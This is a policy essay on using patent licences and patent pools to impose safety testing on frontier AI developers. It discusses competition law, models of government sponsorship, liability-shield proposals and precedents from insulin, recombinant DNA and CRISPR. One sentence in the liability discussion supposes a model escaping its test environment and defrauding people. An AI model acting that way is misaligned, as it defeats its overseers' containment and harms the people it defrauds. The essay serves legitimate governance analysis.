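If membership of an AI pool were worth about $700,000 a year to a frontier developer, the developer would reject safety duties that cost more than that. Thorough tests of several new models could easily cost more. A pool that mainly offers protection from lawsuits could probably ask for incident reports or a published safety policy. To demand extensive testing, it would need to license a method that saves developers far more money.

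### Improvements from licensees

A grant-back term in the licence could give the body rights to methods that a developer later creates with its own money. The aircraft pool worked partly this way, since members had to share patents they acquired after joining. The term would cost no public money, but developers would see it as a drawback of signing. They might also keep their best improvements secret, so the body would need some way to find out about them.

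A non-exclusive grant-back would leave the developer free to license its improvement to a firm that had refused the safety commitments. An exclusive one would prevent this, but would take more from the developer and carry a greater risk under competition law. The body could instead let the developer keep its patent, on condition that it licensed the improvement only to firms that accepted the same safety duties. This would work like copyleft and could extend the duties to methods the body did not own.

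Grant-backs cannot start the collection, because a developer will accept one only if the body already has something the developer wants. They also cover only improvements to what the body has licensed, so a developer that invented a completely different training method could keep all the rights to it.

### When competition law allows a pool

Competition law does not forbid patent pools in general. The 2017 guidelines of the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission recognise that a pool can combine technologies that work together, reduce negotiation and end deadlocks like the one over aircraft. Pools become suspect when they reduce competition between technologies or companies. In *United States v. Associated Patents* (E.D. Mich. 1955), the government accused machine-tool makers of using a pool to divide the market, with each company getting its own type of machine. In *United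 States v. General Instrument Corporation*, the government alleged that a patent-holding company gave its owners free licences but charged a competitor an unreasonably high royalty.

The safety scheme gives the body a reason to acquire competing patents, which may concern competition regulators. Suppose two companies hold patents on different methods for cutting training costs. If the body acquires only one patent, a developer that dislikes the safety terms can license the other. Acquiring both would give the body much more influence, but it would also remove the competition between them. Regulators look far more favourably on pools of complementary patents, which developers need to use together, than on pools of substitutes.

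European guidelines issued in 2014, alongside a regulation on technology transfer, set out when a pool is generally safe from challenge. The regulation expired on 30 April 2026, and the Commission's draft replacement kept a similar approach to pools. Two of the seven conditions in the 2014 guidelines would be awkward for a licensing body:

- **Non-exclusive contributions.** Owners must remain free to license their patents outside the pool, so a developer could avoid the safety commitments by going directly to an owner.
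- **Open licensing.** The pool must license everyone who asks on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The body could argue that a safety test that applies equally to every developer meets this standard, but a firm that failed the test might disagree.

Marks & Clerk, a firm of patent attorneys, expects questions about fair terms to arise for SAIL too. A pool that fell outside the European conditions would not automatically be illegal, but its members would have to show that its benefits outweighed the harm to competition. Exclusive grant-backs also lost the automatic protection of the 2014 regulation and needed individual assessment.

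A joint refusal to license a developer is the riskiest step for a pool. The US guidelines do not require pools to admit everyone, but refusal can harm competition if the members together have market power and the excluded firm cannot compete without the patents. A safety licence has the most effect under those same conditions.

US courts have also been sceptical of safety as a defence. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer of gas heaters alleged that utilities would not supply gas for its product because it lacked a trade association's seal of approval, and that its competitors influenced the association's safety tests. The Supreme Court let the claim of an unlawful boycott go ahead. In 1978, the Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that the Sherman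 Act does not allow the argument that competition is itself unreasonable.

The licensing body could reduce the risk by buying its patents outright and keeping AI developers off its board, so that no group of competitors decided on a refusal. Published tests and an independent appeal would make it harder to accuse the body of favouring particular companies. A body that developers formed by pooling their own patents would need stronger legal protection, and US law offers several kinds:

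1. **A business review letter.** The Justice Department can tell a proposed pool whether it currently intends to challenge it, as it did for pools covering video compression and mobile phones. The letter does not stop private companies from suing.
2. **Registration under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act.** This limits successful claimants to their actual losses, instead of the usual triple damages. But it protects joint research and production, and would not cover an agreement to restrict the licensing of patents that members already owned.
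3. **A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act.** Companies that cooperate under a government-approved plan for national defence gain a defence against antitrust claims. The Attorney General must first find that no less anticompetitive plan would achieve the purpose.
4. **A new statute.** Congress could allow members to refuse licences jointly to firms that do not accept published safety commitments, while leaving ordinary law in force for prices, output and the division of markets.

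The new statute would fit the scheme best, since it would protect the refusals to license that a safety pool depends on. It would change only US law, so a pool that also licensed European patents would still have to satisfy the European Commission.

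## How a body can be sponsored by government without being part of it

A licensing body needs public money to buy valuable intellectual property, but a government that supplies the money may want to decide who gets a licence. If the government has that power, the body is effectively a government agency, and the next administration could drop the safety terms. How much control the government gains depends on the form its support takes.

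### Forms of sponsorship

A government can support a private body in five main ways, separately or together:

| Form | What the government provides | What the government can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | A statute that creates the body or sets its purpose | Change the purpose or repeal the charter |
| Money | Regular grants, or a single endowment | Attach conditions to a grant or refuse to renew it; do much less once it has paid an endowment |
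| Board seats | Some or all of the directors | Influence decisions, or control them with a majority |
| Contract | Payment or official status for defined work | Monitor the work and hire somebody else when the contract ends |
| Grant of rights | Patents, or an exclusive licence to them | Set terms for the transfer, and take back rights that it only licensed |

A government charter alone can leave a body fairly independent. Congress chartered the National Academy of Sciences in 1863, but the academy's members elect new members, and the government pays it mostly through contracts for particular studies.

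Federal law forbids a US agency to create a corporation that acts as an agency unless a statute specifically allows it. Without such a statute, the agency would have to fund or hire a body that private people had founded.

### The Medicines Patent Pool

The Medicines Patent Pool (MPP) is probably the closest working example of a licensing body with public backing. It obtains licences from drug companies and passes them on to manufacturers of generic drugs, who sell cheaper versions in poorer countries. Its sponsor is Unitaid, a global health agency founded by several governments and funded in part by a tax on airline tickets.

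Minutes from Unitaid show that its board considered running the Medicines Patent Pool itself with the World Health Organization (WHO), or placing it inside an existing foundation. The board ruled out an existing foundation, which might have had to rewrite its statutes and replace some of its own board. In June 2010 it approved an agreement with a new, independent organisation founded by three individuals under Swiss law, according to OMI USA JPIC's *Medicines Patent Pool Formally Established* (2010). Unitaid provided $4.4 million for the first year, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *UNITAID backed patent pool final drug licence talks can begin* (2010).

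The MPP's own board makes the final decisions, advised by a group of medical experts who evaluate each licence agreement, according to the Graduate Institute (2019). The profile *Medicines Patent Pool (MPP)* adds that the board consists of individual members, while WIPO, the WHO and the World Trade Organization send non-voting representatives. The MPP's authority comes entirely from its contracts with patent owners, and it cannot force a company to license a drug.

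The licences also generally require a manufacturer to meet the quality standards of a strict national drug regulator or of the WHO's prequalification programme, which assesses medicines for international buyers. The MPP therefore does not have to test the drugs itself. An AI licensing body could also rely on outside testers, but few countries have an AI regulator with comparable experience.

Unitaid's money gives it some control over the MPP's scope. The pool began with HIV, and Unitaid's board had to approve the pool's expansion into hepatitis C and tuberculosis in 2015. The Medicines Patent Pool's *Funders* states that Unitaid is still the only funder for those three diseases, through five-year grants. When the MPP wanted to cover other essential medicines, the Swiss government paid for a feasibility study and then for the expansion. France, Japan, Germany and Canada have supported other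 projects. With several funders, the MPP could survive a disagreement with one of them, although losing Unitaid would threaten its core work.

Unitaid has a strong reason to keep paying, because the MPP estimates that savings from cheaper drugs have reached 44.7 times the value of Unitaid's funding. An AI licensing body's benefits would be much harder to measure. If its safety tests prevented a disaster, people might never know, and a government looking for budget cuts could easily conclude that the body had achieved nothing.

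### The internet naming system

The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) is a set of services that maintain the internet's central records, including top-level domains such as .com and blocks of numerical addresses. Until 2016, a California nonprofit called ICANN ran these services under a contract with the US Commerce Department. The department did not appoint ICANN's board, but it could give the contract to somebody else.

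That threat may have influenced ICANN. In 2005, a Commerce Department official asked it to delay approving .xxx, a domain for pornography, after thousands of people had objected. ICANN delayed its decision and later rejected the domain. The applicant appealed to an independent review panel, which ruled in its favour in 2010, and ICANN approved .xxx the following year, after a delay of more than five years.

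The US government announced in 2014 that it would give up its supervision. In August 2016 it accepted a transition plan and said it would let the contract expire on 1 October (Neylon, 2016, *NTIA Gives IANA Transition Plan Green Light*).

The plan also dealt with the IANA name, logos and web domains. If ICANN had kept them, the groups that depend on IANA could still have hired a new operator, but it might have had to use a different name. The IETF Trust's *IANA Intellectual Property* explains that the plan therefore required an owner independent of the operator. The IETF Trust agreed to be that owner. It already held copyrights for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards.

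The IETF Trust's *IANA IPR Community Agreement* (2016) separates ownership from the power to judge ICANN's work:

- The trust owns the names and marks, and licenses them to ICANN.
- Three communities, which deal with domain names, numerical addresses and technical protocols, judge whether ICANN's services meet their standards. If one of them ends its service contract with ICANN because of poor service, the trust must end the matching licence.
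- A coordination group of nine people, three from each community, advises the trust and must approve any transfer of the property.

The IETF Trust's draft *IANA IPR License Agreement* (August 2016) charges no royalty. It requires ICANN to keep its services at least as good as they were before the transfer. Either side has 60 days to fix a breach, followed by 90 days of talks between senior officers.

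An AI licensing body could use the same division. It would own the patents, while a separate technical organisation judged whether developers had carried out their safety tests. The body would then find it harder to overlook a breach by a developer it wanted to keep as a licensee.

However, the coordination group's approval right failed the first time it mattered. The trust was turning itself into a Delaware nonprofit, the IETF Intellectual Property Management Corporation (IPMC), and had to transfer its property to the new body. In July 2024 the trust's chair admitted that the trust had begun transferring the IANA trademarks without the group's approval, and apologised. According to his message, reproduced in *IETF Trust Restructuring & Transfer of IANA Intellectual Property* (Shatan, 2024), the trust had noticed the requirement only during a recent review.

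The group was still discussing its consent in December 2025. Housley (2025), one of its co-chairs, suggested in *Amended IPMC Bylaws are in Effect* that the group approve the transfer after the fact, confirm the old agreements and add "a statement of displeasure with the process".

Some people at the new corporation did not want the property. Levine (2025), in *ALAC Position on the Proposed Amendment to IETF IPMC Bylaws*, wrote that the trust had accepted it as "a temporary favor" and that it had become "a huge time sink". Crépin-Leblond (2026), in *IANA Intellectual Property*, alleges that the coordination group never met or adopted its own rules, and that one person signed for both sides of an agreement meant to repair the transfer. The submission presents these allegations as matters for an independent investigation, not as established findings.

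The lapse probably did little damage, because the property went to the trust's successor. A licensing body that sold a patent to a developer without approval could free that developer from its safety commitments. Holding the patents should therefore be the body's main job. Its overseers would need paid staff and regular meetings, even in years when they had little to decide.

### The Corporation for Public Broadcasting

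The Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) is an example of a private body that depends on one government for both its money and its directors. Congress authorised it in the Public Broadcasting Act of 1967 as a nonprofit to distribute federal money to local radio and television stations. The Act stated that the CPB was not a government agency and barred federal officials from controlling it.

The President nominated its directors and the Senate confirmed them, with a limit on how many could belong to one party. Congress normally approved its funding two years in advance, so that politicians could not immediately punish a broadcaster for a programme they disliked.

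These protections failed in 2025. President Trump tried to remove three directors in April, and the CPB sued. In May, he signed an executive order directing it to stop funding the broadcasters NPR and PBS. Congress then cancelled about $1.1 billion it had already approved for the next two years, and in August the CPB announced it would close. A licensing body with similar funding could run out of money even if the courts upheld its legal independence.

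### Private governance in exchange for legal protection

Dean Ball, an AI policy researcher, proposes giving developers legal protection instead of access to intellectual property. Under *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), a legislature would create a commission to authorise private governance bodies. A developer could choose one of these bodies, meet its safety and security standards, and accept an annual audit. In return, the developer would be immune from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) over harm that users caused by misusing its models.

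The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, for example if a model escaped from a test environment and defrauded people. Ball suggests that legislators could limit the protection to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage.

Ball compares AI to electricity, since nobody expects a power company to pay for crimes its customers commit with a computer. AI has so many uses that a jury might see almost any misuse as foreseeable. Ball therefore prefers technical standards to lawsuits for governing misuse.

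Legal protection has some advantages over a patent as an incentive. It doesn't become obsolete when someone finds a better training method, and a developer cannot invent its own substitute. The government also would not have to buy anything, although people harmed by misuse would lose a chance of compensation. But the protection requires a new statute, whereas a licensing body could begin with ordinary property rights.

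Ball wants several governance bodies to compete, but developers might then choose the most lenient one. To prevent this, the commission could revoke a negligent body's authorisation, which would remove the protection from every developer it covered. In a shorter version for the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball imagines a body that secretly relaxes its rules for one company. After a huge data theft exposes the deal, an innocent company that used the same body also loses its protection and must find another body.

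The threat should make developers wary of a lax body, but the commission might hesitate to carry it out if most of the industry used the same one. A single licensing body would not have to compete with others on leniency, but developers would have nowhere else to go if its tests became slow or pointless.

California considered a similar scheme in 2025. The bill, SB 813, would have let the state's Attorney General license the private bodies, but an appropriations committee held it back. Anton Leicht, another AI policy researcher, discusses the bill in The Dispatch's *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* and raises several objections to outsourcing oversight:

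- **Private overseers can fail badly.** Credit-rating agencies gave good ratings to very risky loans before the 2008 financial crisis, and serious scrutiny came only afterwards.
- **Lawsuits come too late.** The private bodies could not stop a dangerous release. A developer who expected its next model to transform the world might also care little about being sued.
- **The scheme discourages legal reform.** Developers would join only if ordinary liability remained frightening, so supporters would have a reason not to make it more predictable.
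- **Governments could lose expertise.** Officials who left the details to private bodies would have less reason to follow the technology themselves.

The first two objections also apply to a licensing body, although a patent owner can ask a court to stop a developer from using its method. The third does not apply, because a useful method stays useful when liability law improves. The sponsoring government could answer the fourth by keeping its own AI testers. Leicht would probably support this, since he accepts private governance only if governments expand their own capacity at the same time.

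### Constitutional limits in the United States

A body can be part of the government for constitutional purposes even if a statute defines it as private. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), an artist sued Amtrak, the national passenger railway, for refusing to display a political advertisement. Congress had declared in the law creating Amtrak that it was not a government agency. The Supreme Court nevertheless held that Amtrak was part of the government where constitutional rights were concerned, because Congress had created it by special law to pursue government objectives and the government had kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors.

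A licensing body that Congress created to improve public safety would probably meet the first two parts of that test. Its status would then depend on who appointed the board, so the government should appoint fewer than half of the directors. Even a private board's decision can count as government action if officials coerced it.

If the body counted as part of the government, the First Amendment's protection of free speech would limit the terms of its licences. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think this protection probably covers the algorithms behind AI models, but not the weights. They expect courts to allow a well-designed rule requiring official approval before a model is released. A ban on publishing research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A clause that required testing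 would therefore be legally safer than one that stopped licensees from publishing their discoveries.

The government also faces limits on the conditions it can attach to a benefit. Congress offered money to groups fighting HIV on the condition that they explicitly opposed prostitution. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down this condition because it required the groups to adopt the government's view as their own, and so reached beyond the work Congress was funding.

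By the same reasoning, a public licensing body could probably require developers to test models trained with its method, but probably could not require them to endorse its opinions about AI risk or stop criticising it in public. A duty to publish reports on models that did not use the method would be harder to classify, because it would compel speech about something outside the licence.

There are also limits on the government's power to let private bodies make rules for others. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners set working hours and wages for the rest of the industry. Four years later, it upheld a different coal scheme in which producers proposed minimum prices but a government commission decided them. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court allowed a private company to help calculate the fees for a telephone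 subsidy fund, because a federal agency kept the final say.

An ordinary licence binds only the developers who sign it, so these cases should not stop the body from writing its own terms. If Congress later required every developer to meet the body's standards, an agency would need the power to review and change them. Ball's proposal might also face a challenge if Congress adopted it, because private standards would determine when injured people could sue, while the commission would have no broad power to write rules.

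### Protecting the body from its licensees

AI developers will usually know more about their models than the body does, and may persuade it to accept easy tests. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mark proposes an industry regulator modelled on FINRA, which oversees US stockbrokers. Each AI company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by a government agency. The companies would fund the regulator, so it could pay higher salaries than the government does.

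Mark argues that technology companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal process would at least be visible. But a board seat gives a company a vote, which lobbying does not. A licensing body with developers on its board would also face the competition-law problems of a patent pool. The body should give developers an advisory role and leave decisions to directors with no stake in the outcome. Universities, technical societies and consumer groups could each nominate a director.

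Rules like the IPMC's bylaws could protect those appointments. According to *Update to Recognize the IETF IPMC as the IETF Trust Successor* (Deen, 2026), the board must elect whomever the relevant outside organisation nominates. The board can remove an organisation's nomination rights only with a two-thirds vote that includes that organisation's own director. However, this rule makes a poor choice of nominating organisation very hard to correct.

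Ball suggests requiring employees to sell their shares in AI companies, barring people who recently worked in the industry from the board, and setting a statutory cap on the proportion of staff with industry experience. These rules would make hiring difficult, because many of the best AI engineers work for frontier developers and own valuable stock. The body might have to pay very high salaries or train its own experts.

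Appeals should also be open to people outside the industry. If only developers could appeal, the body would hear complaints only about strict decisions. A safety organisation could, for example, challenge the renewal of a developer's licence if the developer had skipped a test. Wider access would bring more disputes, and the appeal panel would have to examine confidential test results without leaking them.

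### Protecting the body from a hostile administration

An administration might want to close the body, or make it refuse licences to companies that had displeased the President. This would be harder if the government appointed only a minority of the directors, for long terms ending in different years, and could remove them only for misconduct. An independent panel could hear appeals from developers and require the body to give written reasons based on published standards. CAITE's host, which is unspecified, would also need to give such reasons.

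An endowment would protect the budget better than yearly grants. If the body spent $20 million a year and could safely withdraw 4 per cent of the endowment each year, it would need $500 million at the start, plus the cost of any patents. Grants from several countries would require less money at once, but each country might want different safety terms. The body should also own its patents outright, because if a government only licensed them to the body, it could end the licence.

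Congress could still repeal a charter or take the patents and pay compensation. The administration could use the inventions itself or, when awarding contracts, favour developers that refused to sign. Moving the body's headquarters to Switzerland would not remove these risks, since its American patents would remain under American law.

Greater independence also makes it harder for voters to correct a body that performs badly. A government that appointed few of the directors and had no control over funding could do little about a board that demanded useless tests or ignored new dangers. The charter could require an outside review every five years and let Congress replace the board if the review found serious failures. That would restore some public control, but a hostile Congress could abuse the power to replace the board.

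### Avoiding dependence on royalties

A body funded by royalties loses money whenever it expels a licensee. Suppose five developers each paid $4 million a year towards its $20 million budget. Ending one licence would cost it a fifth of its income, and if payments depended on company size, the body would be most reluctant to punish its largest licensee. It would also have a reason to buy profitable patents rather than ones that gave it influence on safety. Its income would fall as its patents expired.

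The MPP avoids this conflict because generic manufacturers pay their royalties to the drug companies that own the patents. An AI licensing body could likewise pay its running costs with public money and use any royalties only to buy more patents. The sponsor would then have to pay for inspections indefinitely, even if licensees were saving hundreds of millions of dollars. A modest annual fee, the same for every licensee and small enough that the body could easily do without it, would recover part of the cost.

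The body could also let a separate panel decide whether a developer had broken its licence, with members whose pay did not depend on royalties. Appeals to the panel would need short deadlines, because a developer could release a new model within the 150 days that the draft IANA licence allows for repairs and talks. Keeping the safety commitments in force during an appeal would mean the developer gained less from delay, but a wrongly accused developer might have to postpone a safe release.

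## Safety conditions in the licences for insulin, recombinant DNA and gene editing

Patent owners put safety terms into licences for insulin in the 1920s and recombinant DNA in the 1980s, and have done so for gene editing since 2016. The main owners were universities, research institutes and a publicly funded council, none of which competed with its licensees to sell products. The licensing body would not compete with its licensees either. The insulin licences let their owners control quality, because the owners could test what each manufacturer made. The recombinant DNA licences earned a lot of money but probably did little for safety, because nobody wanted to check compliance. The gene-editing licences forbid a few controversial uses, which has started a debate about whether patent owners should make such decisions.

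### Insulin

Doctors in Toronto first gave insulin to a diabetic patient in January 1922. The insulin came from animal pancreases, and its strength varied from batch to batch. A weak batch could leave a patient to die of diabetes, and an unexpectedly strong one could lower blood sugar fatally. The inventors transferred their patent rights to the University of Toronto for a token payment, and the university's governors set up an Insulin Committee to manage those rights.

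The committee licensed drug companies, beginning with Eli Lilly in the United States, and required them to submit insulin samples for testing. To measure a sample's strength in standard units, laboratories injected it into rabbits and recorded how far the rabbits' blood sugar fell. A company that refused these terms could not lawfully make insulin wherever Toronto held a patent, and no other treatment worked nearly as well.

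Toronto offered the British rights to the Medical Research Council, which had held a royal charter since 1920. The council licensed British manufacturers and had its own scientists check their insulin. It is probably the closest historical match to the proposed licensing body, because it was funded by a government, controlled patents that firms needed, and required a safety check in return for a licence. Its laboratory scientists also understood the product as well as the manufacturers did.

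Legislation replaced patents as the means of control in both countries. Britain's Therapeutic Substances Act of 1925 required a government permit to manufacture insulin, vaccines and other medicines whose strength chemists could not measure by ordinary analysis. The council's control through patents therefore lasted only a few years. In the United States, Toronto's control lasted until its main patents ran out. In December 1941, just before the last of them expired, Congress passed the Insulin Amendment, which required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to certify batches of insulin before sale. Congress repealed that requirement in 1997.

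The licences may have made these laws easier to write. By 1941, manufacturers had been submitting samples for nearly two decades, so Congress could give the FDA a procedure that already worked. A licensing body for AI could help a legislature in the same way if it published its tests and a record of how well they worked.

### Stanford's plan for recombinant DNA

In 1973, Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California reported a way to join DNA from different sources and copy it inside bacteria. The technique, called recombinant DNA, raised the prospect of using bacteria to make human proteins, including insulin. But many biologists feared that an accident might release a dangerous new microbe.

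In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, issued safety guidelines for recombinant DNA research. They required physical containment, such as secure laboratories, and biological containment, such as weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. But they covered only research that the NIH paid for, so companies that funded their own work did not have to follow them.

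Niels Reimers, who ran Stanford's licensing office, thought a patent could close this gap. In *Stanford's Office of Technology Licensing and the Cohen/Boyer Cloning Patents* (1998), Reimers says that Cohen at first wanted no patent. Reimers told him that a licence could require companies to follow safety guidelines, and Cohen eventually agreed to cooperate. Stanford filed the application in November 1974, a week before the legal deadline.

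Reimers (1976) was less confident in *Licensing Plan*, a confidential draft. He wrote that Stanford could not "legislate morality" through a licence, stop a company from doing hazardous research or prevent an accident. He proposed only that each company say it understood the hazards and agree to take precautions in keeping with the law, good sense and ordinary ethics. But he expected the patent to discourage some dangerous work, because a prudent company would not pay to develop a product unless it was sure it had the right to sell it.

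The same draft warned that Stanford's reputation could suffer if a dangerous microbe escaped, because the public might blame the universities profiting from genetic engineering even if their licences had nothing to do with the accident. A licensing body for AI would run a similar risk if a licensed model caused a disaster. Fear of blame might make the body more careful, but it might also tempt it to play down a licensee's failures.

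Rosenzweig (1976), a Stanford vice president, wanted to go further. In *Thoughts on the Patent Question*, he argued that if basic research carried hazards, commercial development would be "many-fold more dangerous", because companies would face little government regulation and the pressure to produce results could overwhelm the disapproval of other scientists. He suggested that a committee of scientists and non-scientists, perhaps including outsiders, weigh the hazards of each proposed licence against its benefits. The committee, which he compared to those that review experiments on human subjects, might also advise on laboratory precautions.

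Rosenzweig also worried about a conflict of interest. Paul Berg, another Stanford biologist, was leading the scientific debate over safety. Outsiders might suspect that Stanford scientists were urging everyone else to slow down while their university secured the commercial rights. Rosenzweig therefore recommended asking the relevant public agencies whether they approved, and in June 1976 he wrote to the NIH.

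### The options the NIH considered

The NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, asked scientists, companies and members of the public for their views that autumn. He sent them five options, which appear in the National Institutes of Health's *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977):

1. Discourage universities from patenting these inventions, and rely on publication to stop anybody else from doing so.
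2. Ask universities to obtain the patents and then give up their rights to the public.
3. Have universities transfer the inventions to the NIH's parent department, which could license them or give up the rights itself.
4. Let universities keep the patents, but require the department's approval for every licence. The department could insist that licensees follow the NIH guidelines.
5. Let universities keep the patents, and require approval only for exclusive licences.

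Under the first two options, nobody could have imposed safety terms. No one who replied supported giving the patents up to the public. Some supported government ownership, including four members of the committee that had drafted the safety guidelines, and one industry representative found it acceptable.

Everyone agreed that the research needed standards and that the NIH guidelines could supply them, but they disagreed about using patents to enforce them. Companies had reservations about compulsory compliance, but most would accept it as a condition of a licence if the NIH adapted the guidelines to industrial work. Several added that this could only be a stopgap until Congress passed a law or an agency issued rules.

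People who had attended a public hearing on the guidelines that February were generally more sceptical. Some doubted that the patent process could regulate the research, and preferred a single government agency responsible for all recombinant DNA work. One pointed out that universities had no means of monitoring their licensees, so the government would have to do it. Another thought the universities should enforce their own licences, because the government did not usually police private patent agreements.

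All but one of the federal agencies wanted to treat recombinant DNA like any other invention from publicly funded research, which meant that universities could normally keep the patents. The exception was the Justice Department, which argued that the government should own the inventions it had paid for in this field because public interest in the research was so great. The National Institutes of Health said this opinion relied heavily on an early draft of a bill by Senator Edward Kennedy. Later drafts dropped the sections on patents.

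Government ownership would have let one owner set the same safety terms for every publicly funded invention in the field, but it would have given the NIH's parent department the unwelcome task of enforcing them. Reimers recalled another objection, that universities might stop developing their inventions if the government took back any patent that looked valuable.

In January 1977 the Commerce Department, which oversees the patent office, tried a different incentive by offering to process recombinant DNA patent applications faster. Members of Congress objected, and in March the department suspended the offer, except for inventions that made the research safer. Most members of a committee of federal agencies wanted to restore the offer, partly because they thought it would motivate privately funded and foreign researchers to follow the guidelines.

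A government could make AI developers a similar offer today without buying any intellectual property. It would examine patent applications sooner for developers that met a safety standard. Faster examination would matter little to a company that kept its best methods secret, so the government could probably require only light safety duties in return.

In March 1978, Fredrickson announced that Stanford could go ahead under its existing agreement with the government, with one amendment. Stanford could license the patents only to companies that gave an assurance that they would meet the guidelines' containment standards whenever they produced or used recombinant DNA under the licence.

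The NIH concluded that patent agreements were "not an adequate substitute" for legislation, but that this condition was justified while no legislation existed.

The condition also had a gap, because the National Institutes of Health believed that using a patented invention for research did not infringe the patent. On that view, a company could carry out hazardous experiments without a licence and would need one only to begin commercial work. US courts have since interpreted the research exception very narrowly, notably in *Madey v. Duke University* (2002), so a licensing body could probably enforce an AI patent against a developer that was still experimenting.

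### What happened to the safety clause

Reimers drafted a strict clause that required companies to follow the guidelines and send evidence of this to the NIH or its parent department. But the NIH funded research and did not want to become a regulator of industry, so Stanford softened the clause. Reimers recalled about 20 years later that the final version required only something like making efforts to follow the guidelines.

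The signed licences may have been stricter than Reimers recalled. It is unclear whether Stanford ever acted against a company under the clause. If the wording was as weak as he suggested, enforcement would have been difficult. A missing report is easy to prove, but a company accused of making no effort could point to almost any precaution it had taken.

Stanford had a patent that an entire industry wanted and a safety standard that experts had already written, but it still needed somebody to read the reports. A licensing body that plans to pass its licensees' test results to a government agency should therefore get the agency's agreement, and funding for the work, before it offers any licences.

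The clause also came late, as companies began signing licences in 1981, about five years after the NIH published its guidelines. Reimers wanted to license the technique to everyone, and he thought no company would pay for a non-exclusive licence before the patent existed. According to the National Academies, the first patent, on the process, was issued in December 1980, and one on products made in bacteria followed in 1984.

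By then, most biologists considered the research much less dangerous than they had feared, and the NIH had relaxed its rules several times. The licences therefore bound nobody when alarm was greatest. A licensing body that applied for its own patents would face a similar wait, but it could start licensing at once if it bought existing patents instead.

Congress passed none of the bills to regulate recombinant DNA research. Some local governments, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, made their own rules, and the NIH set up a voluntary scheme for companies in 1980. In 1986 the federal government divided responsibility for biotechnology among existing agencies. New medicines already needed FDA approval, however they were made. The licence clause lapsed when the first patent expired in December 1997.

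### Why so many companies signed

Stanford's recombinant DNA licences were a commercial success, eventually attracting 468 companies and earning about $255 million. Stanford charged $10,000 to sign and $10,000 a year, plus a royalty on sales. The first licensees paid a royalty of half a per cent on finished products such as medicines.

The 73 companies that signed by 15 December 1981 got better terms. A report from that year, reprinted in Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News (2011), says Stanford expected all 200 or so genetic engineering companies to buy the rights eventually. New licensees were still joining years later. The National Library of Medicine's *Cohen/Boyer patent information, undated* lists a March 1989 letter in which Stanford sent signed copies of the agreement to Becton Dickinson, a medical technology company.

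Stanford's willingness to license everyone helped. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded, asked early on for exclusive rights to make all polypeptides, which include insulin. Reimers refused because he wanted every company to have access to such a basic tool. This policy was hard to combine with Rosenzweig's committee, which would have examined each licence for hazards and presumably rejected some.

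The low price mattered even more, because licensing officers at several companies told Reimers they would have refused to sign if the royalties had been any higher, and Stanford would then have had to sue. On a drug with sales of $100 million a year, the royalty came to $500,000. If companies would pay only that much to license the basic tool of a whole industry, AI companies may not accept much expensive testing in return for a licence to one training method. But Stanford raised its rates for later licensees, so the limit was not permanent.

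Reimers also set money aside for lawsuits and hired a leading firm of patent litigators before anyone had challenged the patent. Unusually, Stanford opened its correspondence with the patent office to the public while the application was pending. When a lawyer from another company published a list of reasons the patent was worthless, Stanford gave the list to the patent examiner and answered the objections during the examination. This left rivals with fewer new objections to raise in court. Stanford's outside lawyer told Reimers that he had never worked with a patent that seemed more likely to survive a challenge.

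A licensing body could copy this approach by inviting developers to challenge its patents early. It would then learn which patents could support a safety licence before it relied on them. It would lose some of them, which is a good reason to invite the challenges before paying the full price.

Most of these companies could learn the technique from scientific journals without Stanford's help, and some were already using it. Reimers therefore compared the licence to a tax. He believed that the industry would have grown just as it did without the licensing programme. Companies bought the licence to protect themselves from a lawsuit, because it was cheaper than a court case.

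This is encouraging for a body that wants to license an AI method already in general use, because it suggests that an owner can get most of an industry to sign without withholding any knowledge. But the 468 signatures were for a cheap licence with an undemanding safety clause, so they are not evidence that companies would accept costly duties.

They also don't show whether laboratories became safer. Recombinant DNA research has not caused the kind of catastrophe people feared in the 1970s, but little of this is due to the licences. The danger turned out to be smaller than it had seemed, and companies had other reasons to be careful, including the safety of their own staff and the threat of legislation.

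Stanford could obtain patent rights only in the United States because Cohen and Boyer had published their results before it applied. A company could therefore have made a protein in Germany or China and shipped it to American customers. Stanford's lawyers concluded that the International Trade Commission, a US agency that can block unfair imports, could stop such shipments, and Stanford published their opinion. It later obtained patents on products too, which largely removed the problem.

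An AI licensing body could not rely on this threat. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), the Federal Circuit held that the commission's power covers physical articles but not digital files sent electronically. The court had similarly limited the import rule in *Bayer v. Housey*.

### Forbidden uses of gene editing

CRISPR is a technique for cutting DNA at a chosen point so that scientists can change a gene. The Broad Institute, a research centre linked to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, obtained its first US patent on the technique in 2014. In 2016 it licensed the agricultural company Monsanto to use CRISPR in crops, but prohibited three uses:

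- **Gene drives.** These push a genetic change through a wild population much faster than normal inheritance would, and could damage ecosystems.
- **Sterile seeds.** Farmers could not save seed from their harvest and would have to buy more every year.
- **Tobacco.** The institute did not want its technique to help sell a product that kills its users.

The Broad Institute also excludes changes to human embryos, eggs and sperm from its commercial licences. These terms forbid particular applications, whereas the insulin and recombinant DNA licences set rules for working safely. Some of the bans are fairly easy to check. A company could hardly sell sterile seeds to thousands of farmers in secret, although an embryo experiment in a private clinic would be much easier to hide.

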